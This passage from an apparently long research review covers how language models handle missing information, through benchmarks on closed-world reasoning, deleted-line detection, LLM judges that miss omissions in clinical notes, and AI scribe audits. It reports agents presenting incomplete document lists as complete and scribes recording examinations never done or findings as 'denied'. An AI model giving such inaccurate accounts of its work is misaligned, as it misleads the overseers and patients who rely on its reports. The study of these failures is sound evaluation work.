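| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40.8% | 11.8% | 47.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 76.0% | 0.9% | 23.2% |

Tossing a coin for each answer would get both right in 25% of pairs, so Gemma did slightly worse than chance on this measure. Even the plain prompt hinted at the problem with its question about what the absence justified. People who only ask whether a paper exists give no such hint, so over-closure might be more common in their conversations.

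Haiku and Gemma did worse with partial lists than with lists that had the wrong scope. With the plain prompt, Haiku got both answers right in 69.0% of the pairs with a wrong-scope list and 26.1% of those with a partial list. For Gemma, the figures were 44.2% and 2.1%.

The models did worst when the wording only implied that a list was partial. In one example, the question is whether MLConf 2025 published a paper with "structured prompt plans" in its title, followed by a list of three titles. The two versions differ only in whether the titles come from the "master index" of the proceedings or the "highlights digest". Most readers would expect a highlights digest to leave papers out, but the models usually treated it as complete. Across the four main prompts, they answered correctly for 0% to 27.9% of the partial lists in this group, compared with 82.4% to 100% of the complete ones. The gap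 appeared with all four names for a partial source: "highlights digest", "activity feed", "update bulletin" and "briefing summary".

The researchers labeled each item in this test according to how they built it, rather than by asking human readers, though they inspected a sample. Some labels are debatable. For example, saying that a master index "lists these paper titles" does not strictly rule out other titles. But the models' main error was answering "unknown" too rarely, and debatable labels can't explain that, because a stricter reader would answer "unknown" more often.

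### What rules, reasoning and certificates changed

Giving the models the rule for choosing between "no" and "unknown" raised the share of correct pairs to between 50.5% and 67.1%. Also asking them to reason step by step raised it to 68.1% for Qwen, 79.8% for Haiku and 70.9% for Gemma. Gemma improved mainly because over-closure fell from 44.6% to 24.8%. For Qwen and Haiku, over-closure hardly changed, but under-closure fell by more than half.

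Reasoning helped most when the text stated whether a list was complete or partial. With such a statement, direct or paraphrased, the models with the rule and reasoning got both answers right in 94.9% to 100% of the pairs with a partial list. When the coverage was only implied, the figure was 6.4% to 15.1%. Evidently the models could apply the rule when told what the list covered, but they didn't infer that a digest is incomplete.

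Other prompts mostly reduced one error but increased the other. Telling Qwen to answer "unknown" when in doubt lowered its over-closure from 26.9% to 13.0% but raised its under-closure from 13.2% to 30.6%. When asked to review its first answer, Qwen scored 57.7% on the implied partial lists, the best of any model. But with this prompt it answered "no" for 54% of the matching complete lists and 42% of the partial ones, so the name of the source made little difference.

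The researchers also asked the models for a structured *certificate* instead of a direct answer. Each model had to state the question's scope, describe what the evidence covered and whether that coverage was complete, and then judge whether the evidence was complete for the question. Compared with giving the rule alone, certificates raised the share of correct pairs from 60.0% to 66.1% for Qwen and from 67.1% to 75.8% for Haiku, but lowered it from 50.5% to 42.6% for Gemma.

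Some examples prominently mention a complete source other than the list shown. On the partial lists in this group, adding reasoning to the certificates lowered accuracy by 29.8 percentage points for Qwen and 37.2 for Haiku, but raised it by 19.9 for Gemma. A longer chain of reasoning may give a model more opportunity to rely on the irrelevant complete source, but the experiment does not test this explanation.

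The certificates also show where the wrong answers began. A script checked the three fields in order and recorded the first mistake, which was most often in the description of the evidence (50.1% of Qwen's wrong certificates, 45.4% of Haiku's and 72.0% of Gemma's). Gemma described both scopes correctly and then reached the wrong conclusion in only 1.3% of its 1,438 errors. Each model wrote all three fields in a single response, so they may not reflect how it reached its answer. Still, the pattern agrees with the other results, in which the models had more difficulty working out what a list covered than applying the rule.

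### Real proceedings and drug labels

CROWN-QA also includes 533 sets of examples made from real documents. In the sets based on conference proceedings, the question covers two official collections of papers. The model gets all the titles from both collections, all those from only one, or a selection from the two. With the rule and reasoning, all three models got at least 88.7% right on the first two versions. On the selections, Qwen got 66.5% right, Haiku 27.8% and Gemma 3.4%. As with the made-up examples, partial lists caused the most over-closure.

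The other sets use drug labels. In one, the question is whether the "Warnings and Precautions" section of the label for atropine contains the phrase "Impaired Renal Function". The model is given the full section, a single subsection, or the label's highlights, which carry a notice that they do not include everything needed to use the drug. The models with the rule and reasoning answered 94.8% to 100% of the full-section cases correctly, and all of the single-subsection cases. The headings and numbering probably helped, because they show clearly where each part begins and ends.

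One result suggests that over-closure is not a fixed trait of a model. When Qwen was given the rule but not told to reason, over-closure was its more common error on the made-up examples. With the same prompt, it answered "unknown" to every question about the proceedings, including those where it had both complete lists.

### When a model is told what is complete

ClosureBench removes the need to judge completeness. Each prompt states which of the three assumptions applies, lists the kinds of fact for which the record is complete, and explains that a missing fact of one of those kinds is false. The model then answers "true", "false" or "unknown". The benchmark presents 320 scenarios like that of Service F under each of the three assumptions, for a total of 960 questions. In 192 scenarios, the correct answer changes with the assumption. The other 128 are controls, where the record determines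 the answer under all three assumptions.

Belardinelli and colleagues ran six models three times each. Overall accuracy ranged from 71.18% to 99.86%, but the share of the 192 changing scenarios in which a model got all three answers right ranged from 18.23% to 99.31%. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on these scenarios under the local closed-world assumption.

| Model | Overall accuracy | All three answers right | Correct when the answer is "false" | Correct when the answer is "unknown" |
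|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Scout | 71.2% | 18.2% | 4.5% | 52.4% |
| Mistral Small | 80.4% | 27.6% | 31.6% | 31.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.3% | 68.8% | 49.7% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 93.6% | 77.4% | 62.2% | 100% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 95.6% | 78.5% | 57.0% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.9% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 100% |

Overall accuracy is misleading here because many answers don't depend on the assumption about missing facts. A program that treats every missing fact the same way, whatever the prompt states, scores 70% overall but gets none of the changing scenarios fully right. Llama 4 Scout scores only slightly higher overall, at 71.2%.

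Both DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium often answered "unknown" when the prompt had said the record was complete for the relevant kind of fact. For Service F, that means answering "unknown" about deployment even though the prompt states that the list of permissions is complete. These models never made the opposite mistake of reading silence as "no" when the prompt had left the question open.

Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness in a model's outputs, made little difference to overall accuracy but a large difference for some models on the scenarios that matter. DeepSeek V4 Pro's overall accuracy fell by only 3 points, while the share of scenarios it got fully correct fell from 77.4% to 61.1%.

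### When the answer leads to an action

An agent that answers "unknown" instead of "no" may also take the wrong action. In one extension of ClosureBench, the model must approve a request, deny it or ask for more information. It should ask whether Service F has approval if the open-world assumption applies, but deny the request if the closed-world assumption applies, because a missing fact then counts as false. In the closed-world cases where the model should have denied the request, the DeepSeek models and Mistral Medium asked for more information 21% to 23% of the time. Mistral Small did so in 39% of these cases, Llama 4 Scout in 46%, and Llama 4 Maverick in none. A needless question often does less harm than a wrong decision, but people who receive many needless questions may stop reading them carefully.

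Another extension gives the model two sources, only one of which is complete for the listed kinds of fact. DeepSeek V4 Flash treated absence from an incomplete source as a "no" in 29.7% of the relevant cases, though it had never made this error in the table above. Mistral Small mostly made the opposite error, failing to rely on the complete source in 77.0% of the cases where it should have. Mistral Medium gave the right answer 91.6% of the time, but combined it with the right source and the right treatment of absence only 79.3% of the time.

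The last extension changes the completeness assumption during a conversation. At first no kind of fact is assumed complete, then every kind is, and then only some are. In half of the 100 conversations, the relevant kind is still complete at the end, so the answer should remain "false". Llama 4 Scout went back to "unknown" in 97.3% of these, Mistral Small in 78.7%, Mistral Medium in 33.3% and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 4%. Llama 4 Maverick never did. When the list of complete kinds became shorter, the weaker models behaved as if it were empty. Golden and colleagues' program avoided this by keeping an explicit list of the kinds that were still complete.

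These extensions don't involve real tools or approvals, and ClosureBench generates all its questions from templates. The extensions test whether a model applies a stated assumption when making a decision, which is only part of what a deployed agent has to do.

### Why the two studies found opposite errors

With the plain prompt, all three models tested on CROWN-QA made more over-closure errors than under-closure errors, tending to assume that a list was complete. On ClosureBench, most models were more prone to under-closure, often failing to use what they had been told about completeness. The most likely reason for the difference is that ClosureBench states what is complete, while a model in CROWN-QA has to work it out, often from a phrase such as "highlights digest".

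CROWN-QA's results support the first half of this explanation, since over-closure on partial lists nearly disappeared when the text stated what the lists covered and the models had the rule and room to reason. The second half is less certain because the studies have no model in common, and ClosureBench also differs in using formal rules and allowing a third answer. Qwen's results on the proceedings and DeepSeek V4 Flash's results with two sources show that a single model can switch from one error to the other when the task changes. An overseer therefore can't safely correct for a model's errors by assuming that it is always too quick or always too slow to answer "no".

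### Stronger models

Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026. CROWN-QA, from August, used two small open models and one of Anthropic's smaller commercial ones. ClosureBench, from November, used open and mid-priced models. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, nearly solved it, so unclear questions probably did not cause the other models' errors. The result also shows that a model released in 2025 can follow a stated assumption.

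Stronger models also did well in *Not What You Meant* (Bao, Mensfelt and colleagues, 2026), which used harder rules, where each conclusion holds if the other can't be proved. Suppose engineer A is on call if nobody can show that B is, and B is on call if nobody can show that A is. Negation as failure never produces an answer about A, because trying to prove either claim leads back to the other. The facts can be filled in consistently in two ways, one with A on call and one with B. Under one reading of "not", A is on call if that is true in at least one of these cases. Under another, it must be true in both, and under a third the answer is "undefined".

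When the prompt stated which reading to use, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question in the main test correctly. OpenAI's older o4-mini scored 81% on the reading that allows "undefined". Its typical error was to identify the loop as having no definite answer and then answer "false" anyway, a form of over-closure. Three open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters scored between 31% and 74%, depending on the model and the reading.

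So the better models can follow a stated rule about absence, at least in short, well-defined problems. This does not show that they can tell a complete index from a selective digest without being told which it is, and in practice agents often have to. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) reports that many tools return only the first page of results without indicating what they left out.

Agents can pass the same problem on to their users. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) tested whether agents could find every relevant document in collections of thousands of files. Agents running GPT-6.1-Sol and GPT-6-Astra in OpenAI's Codex found 63% to 70% of the relevant documents on average. They rarely acknowledged that their lists might be incomplete, even when they had reviewed less than half of a collection. A lawyer reading such a list can't tell whether the agent rejected a missing court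 case or never opened it.

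## Can language models notice that something has been left out?

An overseer who doubts that an agent's list is complete might ask a second model what is missing. This only helps if the second model can notice omissions. In the easiest test of this ability, a model sees the complete text next to a shortened copy, but in practice it usually has to work out what the text should have contained.

### Naming the deleted lines

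*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tests the easy version of this task. A program deletes about 10% of a document's lines at random. The model receives both the original and the shortened copy and has to list the deleted lines. The 4,302 documents are poems, sequences of numbers such as 117, 121, 125, and GitHub pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code.

The score is F1, which is twice the number of correctly listed lines, divided by the number of lines listed plus the number deleted. It penalises wrong lines as well as missed ones. A model that copied out a whole poem would name every deleted line but score only about 18%. These are five of the 16 results, which cover 14 models:

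| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.8% | 58.7% | 29.0% | 40.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

Llama 4 Maverick, which nearly solved ClosureBench, shows that a model can apply a stated rule about missing facts without being able to spot what is missing. Mixtral would have scored higher on the poems if it had copied them out.

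Reasoning before answering helped only a little. It raised Gemini's average from 63.6% to 71.2% and Claude's from 66.9% to 69.6%, and used about 8,000 extra tokens (pieces of words) per document. Many of the reasoning texts were several times longer than the document, and Fu and colleagues think this suggests the models were trying to reproduce it.

The models also scored lower when fewer lines were missing. Fu and colleagues suspect that a run of consecutive missing lines is easier to recite than scattered single ones. The scoring may explain part of the effect, because two wrong lines reduce F1 to 67% when there are two correct ones but barely lower it when there are 40.

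An ordinary file-comparison program solves all of these tasks, so an agent that can run code doesn't need to do them by reading. The results matter more for what they suggest about texts that no program can compare line by line.

### Why a gap might be hard to see

Models are much better at spotting added lines than deleted ones. When Fu and colleagues inserted sentences from *Harry Potter* into the documents, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored about 99.5% on poems. For deleted lines, the same models without reasoning scored 73.5%, 30.2% and 32.8%.

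Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism that lets a transformer, the type of neural network behind these models, use earlier parts of a text. Each token has a *key*, a set of numbers that the model uses like a label to find the tokens relevant to its current step. The model can find an inserted line by its keys, but a deleted line has no keys in the shortened copy, so there is nothing at the gap to attend to.

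To test this, they put the words "missing line", in angle brackets, wherever a line had been removed. Claude's average score rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1-mini's from 35.5% to 52.1%, and Llama's from 40.2% to 62.1%. A row of ten underscores also helped, but less.

This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. A marker gives the model something to attend to, but it also shows how many lines are missing and where, which would help a person too. The insertion test has a similar weakness, because a sentence from *Harry Potter* stands out in a poem even to a reader who never compares the two versions. The deleted line also still has keys in the original, which the model can attend to, so the order of the documents may matter. When the original comes first, the model can check an inserted line against it as soon as it reaches that line, but it reads a deleted line before it has read the copy.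 Showing the copy first could test this.

### How later models do

Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on contracts, pull requests and collections of maths problems in *The Text Uncanny Valley*, a study of text with stray spaces inside words. They analysed GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku most closely, and describe the detection of deleted lines as still "far from ceiling". All three models scored almost perfectly at finding inserted lines in pull requests. These lines were artificial code changes written to fit the document, so the earlier gap was not only due to the oddness of *Harry Potter*. Reasoning consistently helped GPT-5.2 with contracts, but mostly did not help Gemini.

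However, *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a format for describing evaluations so that others can repeat them, includes a rerun of AbsenceBench with two sets of prompts. The scores were about 98.6% on poems and 100% on numbers, so those parts of the benchmark are nearly solved. On pull requests, the scores were only 44.7% with one set of prompts and 23.4% with the other.

The model scored low on pull requests because it listed lines that were not missing, not because it overlooked the deletions. With the better prompt, it listed an average of 13.1 lines per pull request when 3.8 were missing. Its F1 of 44.7% implies that it named nearly every missing line, along with about nine that were not missing. With the other prompt, it listed 26.1 lines and still found about 93% of the missing ones. F1 treats false alarms and missed deletions alike, but an overseer would much prefer a list of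 13 lines that includes all the missing ones to a short list that leaves some out.

Tong and colleagues tested models from late 2025, so their results may understate what the best models of late 2026 can do.

### Clinical notes with one fact removed

In most real cases, such as when an AI scribe drafts a clinical note from a recorded consultation, nobody has a complete version to compare with. A common way to check these notes is to use an *LLM judge*, a second language model that reads the transcript and the note and reports problems. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how well such judges detect omissions. They work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI.

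They needed notes that certainly lacked a particular fact. They could not use the clinicians' notes in public collections as a standard, because all 98 they examined differed from their own transcripts in at least one important way. They therefore built most of the test notes as follows:

1. A model listed the facts in the transcript, with a supporting quotation for each, without seeing any note. On 27 consultations that already had lists by human authors, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts.
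2. Models corrected the original note against this list, which gave a clean version.
3. One model marked every passage in the clean note that stated a chosen fact, and a model from another company checked the marking.
4. The researchers deleted either all of those passages or only the main one, mostly with a program.
5. Two models from different companies checked the result. For a complete removal, no trace of the fact could remain, not even a paraphrase. The note also had to read naturally and keep all its other facts.

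Removing a fact completely was difficult. Only 71 of 126 attempts passed the last step. The others often failed because the fact still appeared elsewhere in the note. The researchers discarded the failed attempts.

The final test has 293 omission pairs, each consisting of a clean note and the same note with one fact removed. No trace of the fact remains in 150 of the edited notes, a fragment remains in 86, and the full fact still appears elsewhere in 57. An earlier procedure, in which a model rewrote the note, produced 108 of the 293 pairs. Another 202 pairs contain a commission, meaning content that the researchers added or altered.

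### Eight judges, and why adjusting them did not help

Fox and colleagues built eight judges, one for every combination of three two-way choices. Each judge either checked only that the transcript supported the note, or also checked whether anything important was missing. It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10, and it did this either once or eight times, with the eight answers combined. All eight judges used GPT-5.4 with reasoning switched off.

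*Paired discrimination* is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below its clean version, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. A deployed judge has no clean version for comparison, so the table also gives each judge's detection rate (the share of notes with an omission that it flagged) and false alarm rate (the share of clean notes that it flagged).

| Checks | Answer | Times asked | Paired, added or altered | Paired, omissions | Detection of omissions | False alarms |
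|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support | Yes/no | 1 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 9.6% | 8.9% |
| Support | Yes/no | 8 | 0.90 | 0.51 | 9.6% | 7.4% |
| Support | Score | 1 | 0.91 | 0.55 | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| Support | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 2.4% | 2.1% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 1 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Support and completeness | Yes/no | 8 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 42.3% | 32.1% |
| Support and completeness | Score | 1 | 0.90 | 0.59 | 4.7% | 5.7% |
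| Support and completeness | Score | 8 | 0.94 | 0.63 | 8.3% | 6.5% |

Every judge was good at recognising added or altered content and poor at recognising omissions. Asking yes/no judges about completeness raised their detection rate from about 10% to about 40%, but it also raised false alarms from about 8% to 32%, because the judges became more likely to flag any note. Asking for a score made them less likely to flag both complete and incomplete notes. If a judge gives complete and incomplete notes nearly the same scores, no threshold can separate them.

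Asking eight times removes some random variation, but it cannot add a distinction that the individual answers lack. Repeated asking raised paired discrimination on omissions by at most 0.05.

Rewording the instructions helped in one case. The company's own judge was instructed not to treat omissions as errors. Deleting that line did not help, but replacing it with an instruction to report omissions raised detection from 16.4% to 25.6%, with false alarms unchanged at 12.1%. Paired discrimination was still only 0.56.

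The researchers also tried GEPA, a program that improves prompts automatically. It runs a prompt on examples, has a second model read the mistakes and rewrite the prompt, and keeps the versions that score better. The best prompt from the first search flagged 9.1% of clean notes during development. On unseen notes, it flagged 21.9% of clean notes and detected 23.0% of omissions. In a later, more careful search, the best new prompt for a whole-note judge improved paired discrimination on unseen notes by 0.004, far less than the variation between repeated runs of the old prompt.

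Fox and colleagues explain the failures as AbsenceBench does. A judge can find an invented symptom in the sentence that states it, but an omission leaves no sentence to find. Marking the gap would not help here, because anyone who knew where to put the marker would already have found the omission.

### Turning "is anything missing?" into a list of checks

What helped was to replace the open question with many specific ones. A model can search a note for a clindamycin allergy more easily than it can search for whatever is not there. The researchers' version does this in separate steps:

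1. A model reads only the transcript and lists the medically relevant facts, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes unsupported and duplicate facts and grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral. About 38 remain.
3. A third model receives the note and the list, without the grades, and marks each fact as fully present, partly present or absent.
4. The second model looks again for each absent fact. It can overrule the verdict only by quoting the passage that states the fact, and a program checks that the quotation is really in the note.
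5. The system flags the note if any critical fact is still absent.

This detected 24.6% of the notes with an omission and falsely flagged 2.7% of clean notes. Each flag names the missing fact, so a reader can go straight to it.

The last step uses a rule instead of averaging the verdicts because one missing fact among 38 barely changes an average. In a test on 47 consultations, clean notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929. With the same verdicts and the same rate of false alarms, a threshold on the average detected 7.6% of omissions, while the rule detected 20.6%. Extending the rule to supporting facts raised detection to 59.0% on the full test, but the extended rule also flagged 35.7% of clean notes, because good notes leave out many minor facts.

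The second version uses a single prompt, the winner of the first GEPA search. The prompt instructs the model to list the important facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one. The model had no room to do this during the search, which ran with reasoning switched off and a limit of 1,024 tokens. With the same prompt, reasoning set to high and a limit of 12,000 tokens, the model gave nearly all clean notes a perfect 10, so the researchers flagged any note that scored lower. A majority vote over three runs detected 36.9% of omissions with 6.2% false alarms. This version costs about a tenth as much per note as the multi-step version ($0.046 against $0.45), but a score below 10 does not show which fact is missing.

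Both figures call for caution because the researchers chose the two flagging rules after seeing some of the results. The multi-step rule did no worse on the pairs they had not used to choose it, where it detected 27.8% of the omissions.

The likelihood ratio from earlier measures how strongly a clean verdict from each judge supports the conclusion that nothing was left out. Suppose 20% of notes have an omission like those in the test.

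| Judge | Chance of an omission if the judge passes the note | Chance if it flags the note |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight (score, asked eight times) | 19.7% | 24% |
| Yes/no on completeness, asked eight times | 17.5% | 25% |
| Multi-step version | 16.2% | 70% |
| Single prompt with reasoning | 14.4% | 60% |

The two repaired judges are useful when they flag a note, but a pass is weak evidence that the note is complete, because it lowers the chance of an omission only from 20% to about 15%.

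### What made the difference

The list alone accounts for less than a third of the improvement. On the 47 consultations, giving the ordinary judge the list of facts but still asking for one overall score raised its paired discrimination on omissions from 0.57 to 0.63. Asking for a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list raised it to 0.79.

Reasoning also raised the ordinary judge's score from 0.57 to 0.67 and the GEPA prompt's from 0.55 to 0.67, but it made almost no difference to a carefully handwritten prompt with eight worked examples. With both the list and reasoning, the ordinary judge reached 0.70, still below the score for separate verdicts without reasoning. Reasoning did not narrow the gap between omissions and commissions, because the judges also got better at recognising commissions.

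The researchers repeated two of the eight designs with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Paired discrimination was again high for commissions (0.95 and 0.96) and lower for omissions (0.55 and 0.68). But the better design detected about 20% of omissions with at most 3.6% false alarms, and none of the eight GPT-5.4 judges came close to that. Gemini's reasoning, which users cannot switch off completely, may explain some of this improvement. The failure on single notes therefore depends on the model, but both models did better on commissions than on omissions.

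### The omission that neither version finds

Both versions failed when the researchers deleted the main statement of a fact but left a full restatement elsewhere in the note. The multi-step version flagged none of these 57 notes. The single prompt flagged four, or 7.0%, about the same as its false alarm rate. Without these pairs, detection would be 30.5% for the multi-step version and 44.1% for the single prompt.

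Fox and colleagues call this an open problem for the field. They note that the surviving statement was nearly always under a different heading, where someone reading only one section would miss it. An allergy that appears in the plan but not in the allergy list is a real danger. Still, it seems odd to call this a failure to notice an absence, because the fact is in the note. The prompts also discourage the judges from reporting it. A simpler version of the fact check includes an instruction to accept a fact recorded "in an unexpected section", and the single prompt includes one not to penalise a note for recording a fact only once. The researchers suggest checking each section separately, which would be the right way to test for this kind of omission.

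### How far the results reach

The detection rates did not carry over to real notes. The researchers ran both versions on 261 notes from a companion audit of commercial scribes. The multi-step version flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those the audit had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%, respectively. Some of these false alarms may be omissions that the audit missed. With a stricter threshold, the single prompt's detection rate fell to 32.2% and its false alarm rate to 5.2%, so users need to set the threshold on their own notes.

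There is little evidence that people do better. Fox and colleagues did not test human reviewers, but they cite a study by Biro and colleagues in which doctors reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients. The doctors caught about a quarter to a third of the planted omissions and about the same share of the planted factual errors. If that holds for clinical notes, people miss about as many omissions as the best judges here do, but they find omissions about as easy to catch as factual errors. However, the task was different, and the doctors did not have the source document.

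The company's commercial interest is a reason to read the results with some care. It designed the multi-step version, and only one doctor compared that version with the best ordinary judge, siding with it in all ten disagreements. That doctor is an author of the study, but did not know which judge had given which verdict. The researchers have also released the test pairs, prompts and verdicts, and report that the much cheaper single prompt detects more omissions than their own system. A more basic gap is that no outside clinician has confirmed that the removed facts belonged in the notes, since a good short note can leave out some of what a patient said.

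The method also depends on a source from which a model can list what should be there, such as a short transcript that contains all the facts in question. Without such a source, a model has to produce the list from its own knowledge, which it does less well than judging a list it is given. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) compares the two skills on problems with a known, complete set of acceptable answers. Across Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, scores for judging proposed answers rose with size from 0.60 to 0.77, while scores for listing all the acceptable answers rose from 0.26 to 0.48. A model that checks a report of "no prior work" faces the harder task, because it can look for a paper it thinks of but has no transcript that lists the papers that ought to exist.

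## How do AI systems misuse or invent missing signs?

AI systems can miss a gap in somebody else's note, but they can also make false or unsupported claims of absence themselves. An AI scribe may record "denies swelling" for a patient who complained of it, a chatbot may give advice as if the patient had answered "no" to questions that nobody asked, and an agent may report that a database holds no further records after reading one page of results. The evidence is good for some of these errors and much weaker for others.

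### Findings that nobody made

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial AI scribes, labelled A, B and C, and collected 565 notes. The 261 real notes in the omission tests came from this audit. One model searched every note for errors in twelve separate passes. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of the 5,898 more important candidates, and a third settled their disagreements. 618 findings survived, and 177 notes (31.3%) contained at least one.

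Three of the smaller groups of these findings involve missing signs. Most of the findings don't, including the largest groups, which are invented names and sexes, and errors about allergies and medicines.

| Group | Findings | Consultations | Scribe A | Scribe B | Scribe C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote consultation written up as an examination | 42 | 10 | 0 | 11 | 31 |
| Counselling that never took place, and negative history that nobody asked about | 20 | 8 | 0 | 11 | 9 |
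| Swelling or redness wrongly recorded as denied | 16 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 10 |

In one telephone consultation, the clinician says they would normally examine the patient but can't. Scribe C's note still has a physical-examination section that describes the rash. The rash is a positive finding, and the audit doesn't separate normal from abnormal findings in this group. But none of the ten consultations included an examination, so any "lungs clear" or "no tenderness" in the notes' examination sections would be a fabricated negative.

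The negative history that nobody asked about fits the definition exactly, though the same group also contains invented advice. The false denials are a different error. In one consultation, the patient reports inflamed knees and the examination finds swelling and redness, yet Scribe C's note records both as denied. Somebody did look, and the note reverses what they found. This is at least as dangerous as an invented negative, but readers can catch it more easily by checking the transcript, which contradicts the note.

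The 31.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often scribes invent negatives. The audit also doesn't give a rate for telephone consultations, because the researchers had no reliable label for which of the other consultations were remote. The counts in the table are higher than the number of separate mistakes, since several passes could find the same one. For example, the 42 examination findings amount to about 13 distinct errors.

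Even the overall figure depends heavily on how strict the reviewers are. The panel flagged 27.8% of a sample of 115 notes. One of its two main models flagged 54.8% working alone with the same strict instructions, and the other flagged 96.5% when the researchers told it to judge as an informal reviewer would. A doctor among the authors upheld 20 of 21 sampled findings, and an outside clinician upheld all 12 in a separate sample. Both also accepted every rejected candidate in their samples, so they may have tended to agree with whatever they read.

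Fox and colleagues also cite a larger count from *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025). Fifty doctors checked 12,999 sentences from notes that language models had written and found invented content of any kind in 1.47% of the sentences. This rate can't be compared directly with one note in three because it is per sentence. If each note had 25 sentences and the errors occurred independently, about 31% of notes would contain at least one.

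Chest X-rays allow a more direct measurement of false negatives. *HalluCXR* (Wang and Li, 2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions about whether an image showed evidence of a particular finding. Qwen2-VL, a small open model, usually answered "no", both when the finding was present (79.2% of the time) and when it was absent (88.8%). Its "no" therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.792 / 0.888, or 0.89, which lowers a 20% chance of a finding only to 18%. Readers couldn't have guessed this from the model's stated confidence, which was 100% in 89% of its answers across the whole study.

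The study of trainee emergency physicians showed that doctors also document examinations that observers cannot corroborate. But the doctor knows whether the examination took place. An AI scribe that works from sound often can't determine this, because a doctor can listen to a patient's lungs without speaking.

### Questions that nobody asked

Auger and Scott (2026), in *Medical errors in large language models revealed using 1,000 synthetic clinical transcripts*, tested what models do with patient histories that are accurate but incomplete. They simulated 1,000 patients with headache or facial pain, spread equally over 33 diagnoses. For each patient, a program chose symptoms that fit the diagnosis, and a language model turned them into answers to a doctor's scripted questions. The full script covers 40 clinical features. The researchers randomly assigned each patient to a transcript with 20%,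 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of this information.

GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini then read the transcripts, with reasoning set to high. They had to answer "yes", "no" or "inappropriate to decide from current information" for each of three tests: two types of head scan and a lumbar puncture, which takes a sample of spinal fluid. They also chose how soon the patient should see a doctor. Routine follow-up or self-care counted as unsafe if the patient had an emergency such as meningitis.

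| | Full history | 20% of the history |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2: "inappropriate to decide" | 5.2% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5-mini: "inappropriate to decide" | 3.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.2: unsafe follow-up in emergencies | 7.0% | 42.9% |
| GPT-5-mini: unsafe follow-up in emergencies | 9.3% | 54.8% |

GPT-5.2 also listed no more possible diagnoses when it knew less, averaging 5.27 with 20% of the history and 5.28 with all of it.

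Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) also give the figures of 5.2% and 13.8% in an opinion article in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, where they argue that language models are not yet safe for triage without a clinician. They write that the rate "barely moved" and leave out the lower figures for GPT-5-mini. Auger and Scott work at Imperial College London and declare no competing interests. Eight of the opinion article's 13 authors list the company Atman Labs as an affiliation, and the article declares no conflict of interest.

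The increase from 5.2% to 13.8% is hard to interpret without knowing the right rate. Declining to decide is one safe response to a sparse history, but a careful doctor might instead order the scan as a precaution. The follow-up results are more worrying, because the models chose an urgent appointment less often as the history got shorter. They could not answer "inappropriate to decide" to that question, but the urgent appointment was still available as a cautious choice.

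Auger and Scott conclude that the models confuse absence of evidence with absence of disease. The difference matters when the illness is dangerous. Suppose 2% of patients like this one have a bleed around the brain, and the headache starts suddenly in 90% of those patients but only 10% of the others. The risk of a bleed falls to about 0.2% if the patient says the pain came on gradually, but stays at 2% if nobody asked.

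The results fit this explanation, but they could also come from a model that treats missing answers as unknown and relies on how common each illness is. Most headaches in real life are harmless, while the simulation had equal numbers of all 33 diagnoses, so this model would also recommend routine follow-up too often. Every transcript also ended with a statement that the neurological examination was normal, which is a real negative finding. Comparing a patient who denies a sudden onset with an otherwise identical patient whom nobody asked could distinguish the two explanations. A model that gave both the same advice would be treating the unasked question as if the patient had answered "no". Auger and Scott report no such comparison.

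A patient's not mentioning a symptom is also weaker evidence in the simulation than in a clinic. Every consultation opened by asking the patient to describe the problem in their own words. A real patient with the worst headache of their life would often mention it at that point, so not mentioning it is slight evidence against a bleed. The simulated patients could not mention facts the researchers had withheld. This doesn't excuse sending emergencies home, but it may have made the models look somewhat worse than they would with real patients.

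The most alarming figure in the study's abstract, that both models discouraged 100% of lumbar punctures in patients with a bleed around the brain, applies only to transcripts with 40% of the history or less. Over all transcripts in which the procedure was clearly indicated, GPT-5.2 advised against it in 12.5% of cases and GPT-5-mini in 18.8%. Those percentages and their margins of error are consistent with two and three patients out of 16. If those are the counts, the 100% is based on at most two patients.

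### Negative results that the diagnosis ignored

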